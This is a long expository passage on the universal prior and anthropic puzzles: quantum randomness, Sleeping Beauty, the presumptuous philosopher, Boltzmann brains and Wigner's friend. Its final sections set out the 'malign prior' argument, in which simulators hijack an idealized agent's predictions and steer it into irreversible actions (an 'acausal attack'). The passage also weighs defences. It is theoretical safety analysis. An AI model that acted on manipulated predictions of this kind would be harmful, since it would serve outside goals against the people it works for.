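The universal prior also seems to favor patterns in events that quantum theory treats as random. The essay *Born probabilities vs. the universal prior* describes an observer who has flipped a quantum coin a million times and seen no pattern. The Born rule, which quantum theory uses to calculate the probabilities of measurement results, gives every sequence of the next thousand flips the same probability, 2^−1000. But a program that has printed the first million results needs only a short addition to print a thousand heads, whereas most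 other continuations would take about a thousand more bits. The universal prior should therefore assign a thousand heads a far higher probability than a typical random-looking sequence.

The essay concedes that the Born rule is computable and so has some weight in the universal mixture. The observer's probabilities can therefore never fall below the Born rule's by more than a constant factor. But the essay argues that experiments should then be able to detect this factor, yet real quantum coin flips pass every known test of randomness.

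The prior favours a thousand heads over any single random-looking sequence, but it gives far more weight to the nearly 2^1000 random-looking sequences combined. Some programs begin with a short instruction to copy the rest of their bits to the output. When fair coin flips choose the program, these programs print fair coin flips. A program that prints a thousand heads after the millionth flip must also copy the first million results, and it needs extra bits to specify when to stop copying. If it needs 40 extra bits, its weight is about a trillionth of the combined weight of the programs that keep copying. The observer should therefore give a thousand heads a probability of about one in a trillion. This is much higher than the Born rule's figure of about 1 in 10^301, but still far too small for anyone to notice.

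Solomonoff's bound also covers all future flips. If the instruction to copy takes 10 bits, the expected total squared error over an endless series of fair flips is at most about 3.5, plus a constant. Simple programs that predict a pattern from the start fail within the first few dozen flips, so an experimenter will not find their influence after a million flips.

Özkural argues that quantum theory poses no problem for Solomonoff induction, because the probabilities are computable even though the individual results are random. He reasons that any finite physical system has finite entropy, and therefore computable probabilities. But finite entropy doesn't guarantee computable probabilities, since a coin could have a bias that no program computes exactly. A program can still approximate the bias as closely as the observer's data require.

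The essay concludes that coin flips seem to end hopes of explaining our experiences by a simplicity prior, as UDASSA tries to do. But if the universal prior sets the actual chances of what an observer sees, and the instruction to copy takes 10 bits, then the prior gives every sequence of flips at least 1/1,024 of its Born-rule probability. All the flips the observer ever sees, taken together, can therefore count against such a theory by a factor of at most 1,024.

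The same mathematics applies to someone whom an experimenter copies repeatedly. In each round, one copy sees red and the other sees blue, and the experimenter then copies both. After a thousand rounds there are 2^1000 people, and if we count them all equally, almost all have a record of colours that looks like coin flips. They should give red a probability close to 1/2 in the next round, even if their universal machine favoured red by 8 to 1 at the start. Anna and Ben, who see different colours only once, have no such record to learn from.

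## Whether more observers make a theory more probable

In the copying experiment with two colours, the number of people doubles every round under every theory of the colours. When theories imply different numbers of observers, a reasoner also has to decide whether a larger number makes a theory more probable. SIA favours theories in proportion to their number of observers, while SSA with a narrow reference class gives no advantage for a larger number. Under the universal prior, the effect depends on how many bits it takes to find each observer, because the prior adds up the weights of the programs that find them.

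### Sleeping Beauty in bits

Sleeping Beauty wakes once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. If both worlds take the same number of bits to describe, the probability of heads depends only on how many bits it takes to locate each of the three awakenings within its world.

As before, heads gets 1/3 if all three addresses have the same length. If the program instead draws at random from the awakenings in a world, the two after tails share the weight that the single awakening after heads has to itself, and heads gets 1/2. The self-delimiting code for the numbered rooms gives a third result. It uses one bit for the number 1 and three bits for the number 2, so heads has a weight of 1/2 and tails has 1/2 + 1/8:

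P(heads) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/8) = 4/9

| How the program finds an awakening | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Heads, once she hears it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses of equal length | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| A random draw within the world | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Numbered awakenings | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 1/2 |

Numbering the awakenings gives Monday a one-bit address whether the coin lands heads or tails, which avoids the awkward conclusion that a fair coin nobody has tossed yet has a 2/3 probability of heads. But Beauty then has to think that, if the coin lands tails, today is four times as likely to be Monday as Tuesday.

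A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *Solomonoff induction and Sleeping Beauty*, argues that the prior gives heads a probability of 1/3 once we count every way of describing an awakening. "Heads" alone identifies one awakening, and "Tuesday" alone identifies another. Identifying the Monday awakening after tails takes two facts, and therefore an extra bit, but the facts can go in either order ("tails, Monday" or "Monday, tails"). Each of these two descriptions has half the weight of a one-fact description, so all three awakenings get equal weight.

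This count leaves out "Monday, heads", which also identifies the awakening after heads, and "tails, Tuesday", which also identifies the Tuesday awakening. If we include them, the weights are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 3, and heads gets 3/8. The post conjectures, without proof, that the same method leads to SIA in general.

Philosophers still argue about the original problem. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, asks what happens if Beauty dreams. While dreaming, she gives heads a probability of 1/2. When somebody wakes her, she learns that she wakes today, which makes heads less probable. For example, if she dreams on both days however the coin lands, and considers all four combinations of coin and day equally likely, waking rules out heads on Tuesday and lowers the probability of heads to 1/3. A program that draws at random from her dreams, rather than from her awakenings,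 would give the same answer.

### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA concerns two theories of the universe that are equally simple and fit all the data so far. The universe contains 10^24 observers according to the first theory and 10^36 according to the second. Physicists are about to run an experiment that will decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already a trillion times more probable. If the experiment favoured the first theory by a billion to one, she would still favour the second by a thousand to one.

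The argument for favoring the theory with more observers is that most observers who do so would be right. Suppose there are many universes, half with the larger population and half with the smaller, and everyone bets that theirs has the larger one. Everyone in the less populated universes is wrong, but they make up only about one in a trillion of all observers. To reject this argument, we have to count universes instead of observers.

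For the universal prior, suppose that all these observers have your evidence. Since the two theories are equally simple, we only need to compare

Σ 2^(−length of address), summed over the observers in each universe

If a program first counts the N observers and then reads an observer's address as a fixed-length number, each address takes about log₂ N bits. This is 40 bits in the smaller population and 80 in the larger. Summing 2^(−log₂ N) over all N observers gives 1 in both cases, so the theories tie.

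Observers' addresses must be self-delimiting, so by Kraft's inequality their weights can sum to at most 1. Under the code for the numbered rooms, the smaller population's addresses already sum to 1, less about one part in a trillion, and the larger population can add no more than that remainder. Addresses of only log₂ n bits for observer number n are not self-delimiting. Their weights sum to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which is about 28 for the smaller population and 56 for the larger, and grows without limit as the population grows. This kind of calculation lies behind the claim in another LessWrong post, *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher*, that a universe with a trillion times as many copies of you is only a few times as likely.

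Using coordinates as addresses gives the same answer as SIA. As estimated earlier, about 340 bits are enough to pick out any brain-sized region of the visible universe at any time. If both universes have the same size and duration as ours, every address has 340 bits. The sums are then 10^12 × 2^−340 and 10^24 × 2^−340, so the universe with the larger population is favored by a trillion to one.

These results differ because the sum measures how much of the weight of all possible addresses leads to someone like you. Every number in an index leads to an observer, but most coordinates lead to empty space, so with coordinates a more crowded universe has a larger sum. If the second universe has more observers only because it is a trillion times larger, its coordinates need about 40 more bits each, and the theories tie again.

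The universal prior includes both programs that locate an observer by index and programs that use coordinates. Only the index requires a definition of an observer. If this definition adds D bits, the index contributes 2^−D in either universe, while coordinates contribute about 2^−300 in the emptier universe and 2^−260 in the more crowded one. If D is below 260, the two theories are nearly tied. If D is above 300, the more crowded universe is favored by almost the full factor of a trillion that the philosopher claims. D may well be above 300, since 300 bits is less than forty characters of text. But any program that turns a brain's activity into data may already contain much of the definition, which would make D smaller.

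The other views do not support her. The two-step prior gives a world its full weight however many people in it have your evidence, and infra-Bayesian physicalism does not count copies. In Müller's theory, the chance of each experimental result depends only on the observer's own state. But because the two-step prior ignores the number of observers, experiments no longer help to distinguish theories in a very large universe, as the example of measuring a constant of nature showed.

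*Solomonoff induction and Sleeping Beauty* defends the philosopher with a thought experiment. A being tells you that there were 10^36 observers until a minute ago, when it pressed a button that tossed a fair coin. On heads, the button killed all but a random 10^12 of them, and on tails, it did nothing. You are alive, so tails seems overwhelmingly likely.

That conclusion is right, since your chance of surviving if the coin landed heads was 10^−24. But the people who died existed before the toss, so SSA can include them in the reference class and reach the same conclusion. The universal prior also gives this result, because most of the programs that fitted your data before the toss stop fitting if the button kills their observers. The button does not show that the philosopher is right, because nobody selected you from a fixed population before deciding which cosmology to create.

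### Bets on being copied

*Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* tries to show that a reasoner who uses the simplicity prior can lose a series of bets whatever happens. An experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to copy you. Telling two copies apart takes one bit, so you assign probability 1/2 to not having been copied and 1/4 to being each copy. The experimenter later shoots one copy. The post claims that identifying the survivor no longer takes the extra bit, so you now assign 1/2 to not having been copied and 1/2 to being the survivor.

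Everyone involved gets the same offers to bet chocolate bars, without knowing which person they are. Bets A and B take place after the copying, and bet C after the shooting.

| Bet | If you were not copied | If you are the copy that survives | If you are the copy that dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| B | 0 | −0.5 | +1 |
| C | −2 | +2.1 | – |
| Total | 0 | −0.3 | −0.9 |

With the post's probabilities, each bet has a positive expected value, so you accept all three. Nobody ends up ahead, and both copies lose.

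The best reply in the discussion is that the probabilities after the shooting are wrong. Solomonoff induction assigns weights to programs for a person's whole history. Surviving rules out the programs for the copy who died but does not shorten the others. The odds between not having been copied and being the survivor therefore stay at 1/2 to 1/4. The probabilities are then 2/3 and 1/3, so you turn down bet C.

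The post's defender answers that everyone might know in advance which copy will survive. If "the survivor" is then a short description, locating that copy takes no extra bit. But the description is just as short before the shooting, so the survivor should have had the higher weight all along. Another participant points out that if coordinates locate people, copying someone adds a second place to point to, and all three people get 1/3. The next table shows the result under each way of assigning weights. It uses the numbered-room code for the case in which the survivor is easier to find.

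| How the program finds people | Not copied, survivor, other copy | After the shooting | Bets accepted | Final totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One extra bit for each copy | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 2/3, 1/3 | A and B | +2, −2.4, −0.9 |
| Coordinates | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 | B and C | −2, +1.6, +1 |
| Survivor is number 1, other copy is number 2 | 4/9, 4/9, 1/9 | 1/2, 1/2 | C only | −2, +2.1, 0 |
| The post's combination | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2 | A, B and C | 0, −0.3, −0.9 |

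With any consistent set of weights, at least one person ends with a net gain from any bets of this kind. If you accept only bets with a positive expected gain, and death removes people without changing the relative weights of the rest, the weighted sum of the final totals must be positive, so at least one total must be positive. The post arrives at a loss because it uses one code before the shooting and another afterwards.

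Another reply is correct that Solomonoff induction only predicts data, so a bet also needs assumptions about what the people care about. But this does not explain the loss, because each column of the bets records one person's own chocolate.

The assumptions matter more when one person collects the winnings from several awakenings. Suppose that Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/2 both on Sunday and whenever she wakes. On Sunday she is offered a bet that loses $15 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and at each awakening she is offered one that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. If we add a cent to the winnings in each bet, she prefers to accept them all. After heads she has lost $15 and won $10, and after tails she has won $15 and lost $10 twice, so she is about $5 poorer either way.

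The same trick, with different stakes, can exploit Beauty if she assigns heads a probability of 4/9, but not if she assigns it 1/3. However, she can keep her 1/2 and refuse the waking bet if she realises that accepting it once means accepting it twice after tails. Armstrong (2011) holds that a few principles settle the variants of Sleeping Beauty once the decision problem is fully specified. Milano, in *Bayesian Beauty*, argues that 1/3 follows from ordinary Bayesian rules if the problem is represented correctly, which would explain why such bets cannot exploit someone who assigns 1/3.

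### Infinitely many observers

SIA has greater difficulty with infinite populations. It gives a world with infinitely many copies of you infinitely more weight than any finite world, so no experiment could favour the finite one. It also requires dividing the infinite world's probability equally among the copies, but infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1.

The code for the numbered rooms has neither problem. The addresses of the first million rooms have a combined weight about one millionth less than 1, and those of an endless row of rooms add up to exactly 1. So if the two worlds are equally simple, the infinite one is only about one part in a million more probable. Someone who lives in the infinite world also has a definite chance of being in each room.

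This result depends on giving the rooms very unequal weights. Room 1 has half of the total weight, and the infinitely many extra rooms each have so little that together they add almost nothing. A different code can make the weights more equal, but the extra rooms then add more. For example, an address could begin with the number of binary digits in the room number, written in the earlier code, followed by those digits without the first, which is always 1. The address of room 1,000,000 would then have 28 bits instead of 39, and the odds in favour of room 1 over room 1,000,000 would fall from about 275 billion to one to about 134 million to one. But the infinite row would have about 5.6 per cent more weight than the row of a million.

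No code can avoid this trade-off entirely. If the weights add up to 1, at most a thousand rooms can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more. The same reasoning applies to any positive threshold, so in an infinite row, all but finitely many rooms must fall below it. Every way of assigning ordinary probabilities to an infinite list of people has this inequality, so it is not specific to the universal prior.

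Dorr and Arntzenius consider treating people equally in finite worlds and unequally only in infinite ones. The occupants of rooms 1 and 2 would then have equal chances if the corridor ended after a trillion rooms, but could have unequal chances if it never ended. It is strange for their relative chances to depend on whether there is a wall so far away. The alternative is to accept unequal chances in finite corridors too, although the mathematics doesn't require them there.

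### Boltzmann brains

Some cosmological models predict a universe that lasts long enough for random fluctuations to produce vast numbers of Boltzmann brains. Suppose, as in an example of Müller's, that Bob lives on an ordinary planet and that 10^90 Boltzmann brains exactly match his present state, including his memories. The brains are about to have strange, disordered experiences. If Bob counts everyone in his state equally, he should be practically certain that he is about to have such experiences too.

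A reasoner who weights observers by their addresses can avoid this conclusion. Suppose a random region of spacetime contains a brain matching Bob's state with probability 2^−S. The weights of all addresses sum to at most 1, so the expected combined weight of the matching brains is at most 2^−S, even if there are infinitely many. If a match has to reproduce a gigabyte of information about Bob's brain, S is about 8 billion.

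Bob's weight depends on the code. If a program numbers the regions in order from the Big Bang, Bob is in one of the first 2^340. His address in the numbered-room code then has at most 681 bits, and he far outweighs all the Boltzmann brains together. But if every region in the universe's history has an address of the same length, Bob counts the same as each brain, and together they outweigh him by 10^90 to one. The universal prior includes both codes, and Bob's short address in the first decides the total, so he should expect not to be a Boltzmann brain for the same reason that people in the numbered rooms should expect to be in room 1.

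For Müller, Bob and the brains share one observer state, as Anna and Ben did, so he asks only what Bob will see next. His answer does not depend on the number of brains. He considers two programs that would give Bob the future of a Boltzmann brain. One searches the universe in a simple pseudo-random way for any growing record of an observer. It is short, but it has almost no chance of producing Bob's particular memories. The other searches for a brain with exactly those memories, so it has to contain a full description of them. Both contribute much less to the prediction than a program that computes the planet and finds Bob on it.

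Another program computes Bob's ordinary life up to now and then switches to noise. It needs extra bits only to specify when to switch. Each disordered experience is unlikely under this program, but there are many of them, and their combined chance is about 2^−40 if specifying the moment takes 40 bits. Bob should therefore still expect an ordinary day, though by a smaller margin than comparing only Müller's two programs would suggest.

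### What cosmologists assume about observers

*On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (Jones and Müller, 2024; published in *Quantum* in 2026) examines how cosmologists use Boltzmann brains to reject models. One argument, taken from Carroll, is that in a universe dominated by Boltzmann brains I would probably be one, and I am not. Another is that such a model undermines itself, because if my memories arose by chance, I have no reason to trust the physics that led me to the model.

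Both arguments assume that if N copies of a person exist and M of them are Boltzmann brains, the probability that she is one is M/N. Jones and Müller restate this as a claim about what she will observe. If she looks through a telescope, she should expect to see thermal noise instead of the usual background radiation. They point out that physics does not provide this probability. A complete theory of the universe can describe what each of the N copies will see, but no quantity in it represents what "you" will see.

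They call this kind of gap Restriction A. A physical theory cannot always give one probability distribution that covers the observations of all agents. Adding a rule such as equal shares gives each person a probability, but these probabilities may be inconsistent with each other. In a simplified version of one of their examples, a coin toss decides whether a machine makes a hundred copies of Freya or leaves her as she is, while her colleague Wigner remains a single person. All of them will see how the coin landed. Under equal shares, Freya gives the result that leads to a hundred copies a probability of 100/101, but Wigner gives it 1/2. No single distribution can include both numbers, because Freya and Wigner always see the same result.

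A supporter of SIA can accept that Freya and Wigner have different evidence about who they might be. But that makes it harder to treat either number as simply the probability that the coin landed that way. The universal prior can produce the same disagreement if the addresses are coordinates and each copy adds another location that an address can specify.

Jones and Müller claim that a cosmologist needs some rule, such as equal shares, before she can reject a model for having too many Boltzmann brains. They don't claim that equal shares are wrong, but they note that equal shares fail for infinitely many copies, and they offer Müller's rule as one alternative. Under equal shares, an ordinary sky is strong evidence against a universe with 10^90 Boltzmann brains for every Bob. But under Müller's rule, or under a code that favours regions soon after the Big Bang, Bob expects an ordinary sky in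 that universe too, so seeing one gives him almost no reason to reject the model.

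## Whether simulators could exploit the prior

Bob could discount the Boltzmann brains because a program needs a very long address to find one that happens to match him. But people who copied his experiences on purpose could put the copy somewhere with a short address. Christiano argued in 2016 that this makes the universal prior exploitable, and Xu (2020) developed the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. "Malign" means that some heavily weighted programs contain people who want to change a reasoner's predictions for their own purposes.

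### The argument in six steps

1. The universal prior penalises a program's length but not its running time, so a short program can compute a large world for an extremely long time.
2. In some of these worlds, intelligent life evolves and spreads.
3. Some of that life wants to affect other worlds. It works out where reasoners use the universal prior to make important decisions, and what data they have.
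4. It copies a reasoner's data to a place in its own world that a short bridge rule reads.
5. A program that computes this world and applies the short rule then prints the reasoner's data. It may be shorter than the honest program, which computes the reasoner's own world but needs a long bridge rule.
6. At a moment that matters, the simulators make their copy depart from what will really happen. If programs like theirs have most of the weight, the reasoner expects what the simulators chose.

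The simulators do not have to exist to affect the reasoner's predictions. Those predictions depend on what each program would print, and calculating this program's output includes calculating the simulators' choices.

Xu illustrates the fifth step with a made-up version of the programming language Python in which you have to type every character of code ten times, except inside quotation marks. Python's exec command runs quoted text as a program, so the shortest way to write almost any program is to type exec with each letter repeated ten times, followed by an ordinary program in quotes. Similarly, the shortest program that produces our data might do so by simulating somebody else's universe.

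For the second step, Xu estimates the description length of a world with intelligent life using Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off. The shortest known program for the game is six bytes long in one language and 32 to 96 bytes in others. Xu guesses that an eight-by-eight starting pattern (8 bytes) could lead to intelligent life, and that 2 bytes can specify which cell to read and when. The total is about 16 bytes, though he considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable. The starting pattern is the weakest part of the estimate. Ten cells are enough for a pattern that grows forever, and twelve for one that copies itself in a related game, but neither pattern is close to intelligence.

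### The price of choosing a target

Suppose the laws of our world take 16,000 bits to specify, as Hutter guessed, and the bridge rule for a particular camera takes 1,000. The program that uses our world's laws directly is then 17,000 bits long. If the simulators' world takes 200 bits and the rule for reading their copy takes 100, their program is 300 bits long, which seems to make it 16,700 bits shorter.

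This leaves out the bits needed to specify whose data to copy. The simulators could choose among countless reasoners in countless possible worlds, and by Kraft's inequality, all the data streams they produce have to share the weight of the 300-bit program. If they divide it equally among 2^50 streams, each gets only as much weight as a 350-bit program would. They could put all the weight into one stream, but they would probably choose some other reasoner's data.

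Suppose the simulators favor simple worlds to the same degree as the universal prior. Choosing our world then takes them 16,000 bits, as many as the honest program needs to state our laws. They save bits when choosing an observer within it, because they are interested only in people who make important decisions and ignore stars and dust. They also find the camera and read its pixels themselves, so the program doesn't need instructions for that. In the table, their choice of observer takes 300 bits instead of 1,000. All the numbers except the figure for our laws are invented.

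| | Honest program | Simulators in a 200-bit world | Simulators in an 800-bit world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulators' world | – | 200 | 800 |
| Rule for reading their copy | – | 100 | 100 |
| Our world | 16,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Which observer | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Total bits | 17,000 | 16,600 | 17,200 |
| Weight relative to the honest program | 1 | about 10^120 | about 1 in 10^60 |

Both hypotheses have to specify our world, so those bits cancel. The simulators' hypothesis is then shorter only if their own world and the rule for reading it take fewer bits than the hypothesis saves on the bridge rule. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, makes nearly the same comparison. He calls the simulators' universe Adversaria and the reasoner's universe Predictoria, and asks whether Adversaria's laws take more bits to describe than a pointer to one particular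 reasoner in Predictoria, but he cannot tell.

Xu's own comparison makes the argument look stronger than this. He compares his 10 to 1,000 bytes with the megabyte or more of data that a reasoner would have, and concludes that the simulators have nearly a million bytes to spare. But a program can be much shorter than the data it produces. The honest program in the table is about two kilobytes long, and bits that record chance events would lengthen both programs equally.

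Xu also thinks that the simulators would concentrate on reasoners whose universal machine happens to give the simulators' world a short description. He guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use such a machine, and that one decision in a thousand is important. The simulators would save 30 to 40 bits by ignoring the other universes and decisions. That could decide a close contest, but it would not change either result in the table.

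Dai, whose response Wyeth quotes, tries to avoid the added complexity of a second set of laws by supposing that both universes have the same laws and differ only in how they begin. A simulation then has about as much weight as the original, and a trillion simulations together outweigh it. That last step depends on how the copies are located, because they count a trillion times if located by coordinates but share a fixed weight if located by an index. Dai also has to assume that civilisations like ours often go on to run simulations of this kind.

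An honest program could also use the simulators' trick, searching worlds for somebody making an important decision and printing that person's data. Without simulators to recognise such a decision, the program would have to include a definition of one. Wyeth points out that if a program could specify intelligence directly, pointing to the reasoner would be simpler than bringing in Adversaria. The argument therefore requires that describing a world whose inhabitants can recognise an important decision takes fewer bits than defining an important decision. Evolution makes this plausible, because simple rules might produce creatures that are very hard to define, but nobody has a good estimate of either length.

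### Kappa and Mu

Kosoy and Appel give a version with two superintelligent agents. Kappa is a Cartesian agent in our universe, and Mu lives in a hypothetical one. To affect our universe, Mu can simulate Kappa's surroundings and arrange the simulation so that a very simple bridge rule extracts Kappa's observations. Kappa does not know in advance which universe it is in, and the hypothesis that it is in Mu's simulation has a shorter bridge rule, so Kappa becomes overwhelmingly confident of that hypothesis. Mu can then make the simulation differ from our universe at a point where Kappa will respond with an irreversible action that suits Mu. Kosoy and Appel call this an acausal attack because nothing travels from one universe to the other.

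For this to work, Kappa has to predict what Mu wants. Kosoy and Appel call the necessary theory metacosmology. It would describe which simple universes produce intelligent life and what that life tends to care about.

In a review published below Xu's essay, Kosoy uses a fable to explain the connection with Cartesian privilege. Seven wizards summon a highly intelligent being to save their world. The being soon understands the world's laws, but it keeps asking why it is the Holy One rather than a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea. The theory that the being lives in a simulation explains none of the laws particularly well, but it does explain why the being is the Holy One, since simulators would take an interest in the Holy One and make its point of view easy to find.

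The simulators' advantage thus comes entirely from the bridge rule. A milkmaid who lived in the same world and knew its laws equally well would have much less reason than Kappa to think that anyone was simulating her. She and Kappa could disagree about whether their world is a simulation while agreeing about everything in it. This is the strongest reason to regard Kappa's confidence as a fault in its prior rather than a discovery.

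Wyeth used to think that simulators could not attack the universal prior in this way. He reasoned that if the prior is a good guide and implies that we are probably in a simulation, we should believe it. He changed his mind in part because Solomonoff induction assigns a low probability to running on a computer. It also assigns a low probability to its data coming from a robot and not from the inside of a star, and it may favor extreme theories that explain why they do. He compares this reasoning to that of a Cartesian dualist who finds it unlikely that he would be a thinking being instead of a rock, and concludes that a thinking being must have made the universe with him in mind.

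### What happens after a false prediction

The calculation permanently excludes any program whose output contradicts our data. Xu argues that a program that copies our data and then departs from them doesn't need extra length to specify when to depart, because the simulators decide this and their decision follows from the laws of their world.

Refutation limits the damage. In the second column of numbers in the table, the honest program has only about 2^−400 of the weight. If it is deterministic and correct, the reasoner gives the whole true future at least that probability. This bound allows her to make 400 predictions that each give the truth a probability of 1/2, or a single prediction that gives it a probability of about 2^−400. After that single mistake she would trust the honest program, but this would be too late if she had already made an irreversible decision based on the prediction.

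Dai argues that the simulators can keep their weight from falling over time. When a simulation has departed from reality, they can stop it and use the computer to run a new one that matches everything the reasoner has seen so far. Wyeth replies that a full description must also specify the moment of departure, and that moments with short descriptions become rare. The weights of all the possible moments have a finite sum, so the total weight of those still to come must shrink towards zero as days pass without a departure, while the program that never departs from reality keeps its weight.

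However, the decline can be very slow. Suppose the simulators divide their weight among the days on which they might depart, using the code for the numbered rooms. After 1,023 uneventful days, they still have about a thousandth of their weight, so their lead has fallen from 400 bits to 390. It takes nearly 2,900 years to fall to 380. On day 1,024, the reasoner is still practically certain that she is in a simulation, but she gives a departure that day only a 1 in 2,048 chance. Being confident that she is in a simulation therefore does not by itself distort her ordinary predictions. The danger is greatest when many simulators choose the same moment, as they might if one decision stood out.

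### Simulators and reasoners with limited computers

Xu considers several reasons why the simulators might not bother. They could spend their computing power on things they value at home. They might also want different things, so that their efforts cancel out. He replies that the simplest civilisation may have most of the weight, or that a hundred equal ones could each act with a probability of 1 per cent and lose only about 7 bits each. If reasoners everywhere distrusted the universal prior and stopped using it, though, the simulators would have nothing to influence.

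A more basic objection is that nobody inside a computable world can calculate the universal prior. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, points out that the simulators cannot use the prior themselves or simulate anyone who does, so it is unclear what it means for them to search for universes where somebody uses it. One reply in the same discussion is that methods for the same task often differ greatly in efficiency, so the simulators may understand a reasoner well enough without reproducing her calculations.

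That reply is reasonable, since mathematicians prove many things about uncomputable functions. But the simulators would need to know which of two enormous sets of programs has more weight, and rough knowledge might not be enough. The objection also weakens the reasoner's own guarantee. If her world contains an exact Solomonoff inductor whose predictions affect what happens next, the true description of that world may also be uncomputable, in which case Solomonoff's bound no longer applies.

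Real reasoners have to use approximations. One proposal, the speed prior, adds a penalty for running time. Xu thinks it might reduce the simulators' weight, because their program has to run through the whole history of a civilisation before it prints anything useful. In her review, Kosoy says the problem threatens any agent that favours simple hypotheses, states them in terms of its own observations and can reason well enough to do metacosmology, whatever the details of Solomonoff induction. Such an agent can draw conclusions about the simulators without running their program, as a physicist does about distant stars. One commenter found it hard to imagine being more than 95 per cent confident in any argument of this kind. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice. He notes that for the prior to be malign, Adversaria has to be simple, produce life early and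 care a great deal about other universes, and Predictoria has to be able to reason about Adversaria.

### Does it help to describe the world first?

Hutter's view and UDASSA both count the bits of the bridge rule, so the comparison in the table applies to both unchanged. Hutter's definition selects the shortest pair of programs, so it would select the simulators' pair if that were shorter. Under UDASSA, if the simulated copy has greater measure, you are probably that copy, so expecting the departure is a correct forecast rather than an error caused by the simulators.

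Simulators have even less room to deceive an observer in Müller's theory, because the universal prior sets the actual chances of what the observer sees next. If the simulators' program dominates, the departure it predicts will probably happen. But a different universal machine can reverse a difference of a few hundred bits between programs, and Müller counts only results that hold for every machine. His theory therefore does not determine which program dominates.

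The two-step prior describes the world first, but its basic form makes the problem worse, because a world keeps its full weight if anyone in it has your evidence. The simulators no longer need to choose you or make you easy to find, as long as they copy enough people to include you. Their 200-bit world then outweighs our 16,000-bit world by 15,800 bits, unless the rule for which systems have experiences excludes simulated people.

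A wide reference class restores the penalty. Picking you out of our world's eight billion people takes about 33 bits, which brings the total without simulators to 16,033 bits. If the simulators copy only you from our world, and again choose worlds by simplicity, their total is 16,200. That is 167 bits higher instead of 400 bits lower, because singling you out saves them at most 33 bits. They could still get the lower total by ignoring enough of the other worlds.

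Kosoy and Appel claim only that infra-Bayesian physicalism weakens the attack. Physicalist hypotheses have no bridge rules, so Mu can't gain an advantage from having a shorter one. A universe whose inhabitants simulate the agent in every possible situation also has little influence, because everything happens there whatever the agent does. But Mu could simulate the agent in only a few chosen situations, where the agent's policy would make a difference. The attack could also return through the agent's goals if they needed a rule for translating physics into paperclips, since Mu could arrange its universe to make that rule short.

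Weakening the attack may be enough to make a defence possible. A cautious learner can refuse to commit whenever two hypotheses with a reasonable share of the weight disagree. If the honest hypothesis has a billionth of the weight, the learner can feasibly consider every hypothesis with at least that much. If it has only 2^−400, the learner would have to consider so many hypotheses that it would hardly ever reach a conclusion. Kosoy and Appel expect physicalist agents to be in the first case, but they cannot yet calculate the honest hypothesis's weight because they have not defined a simplicity prior for physicalist hypotheses.
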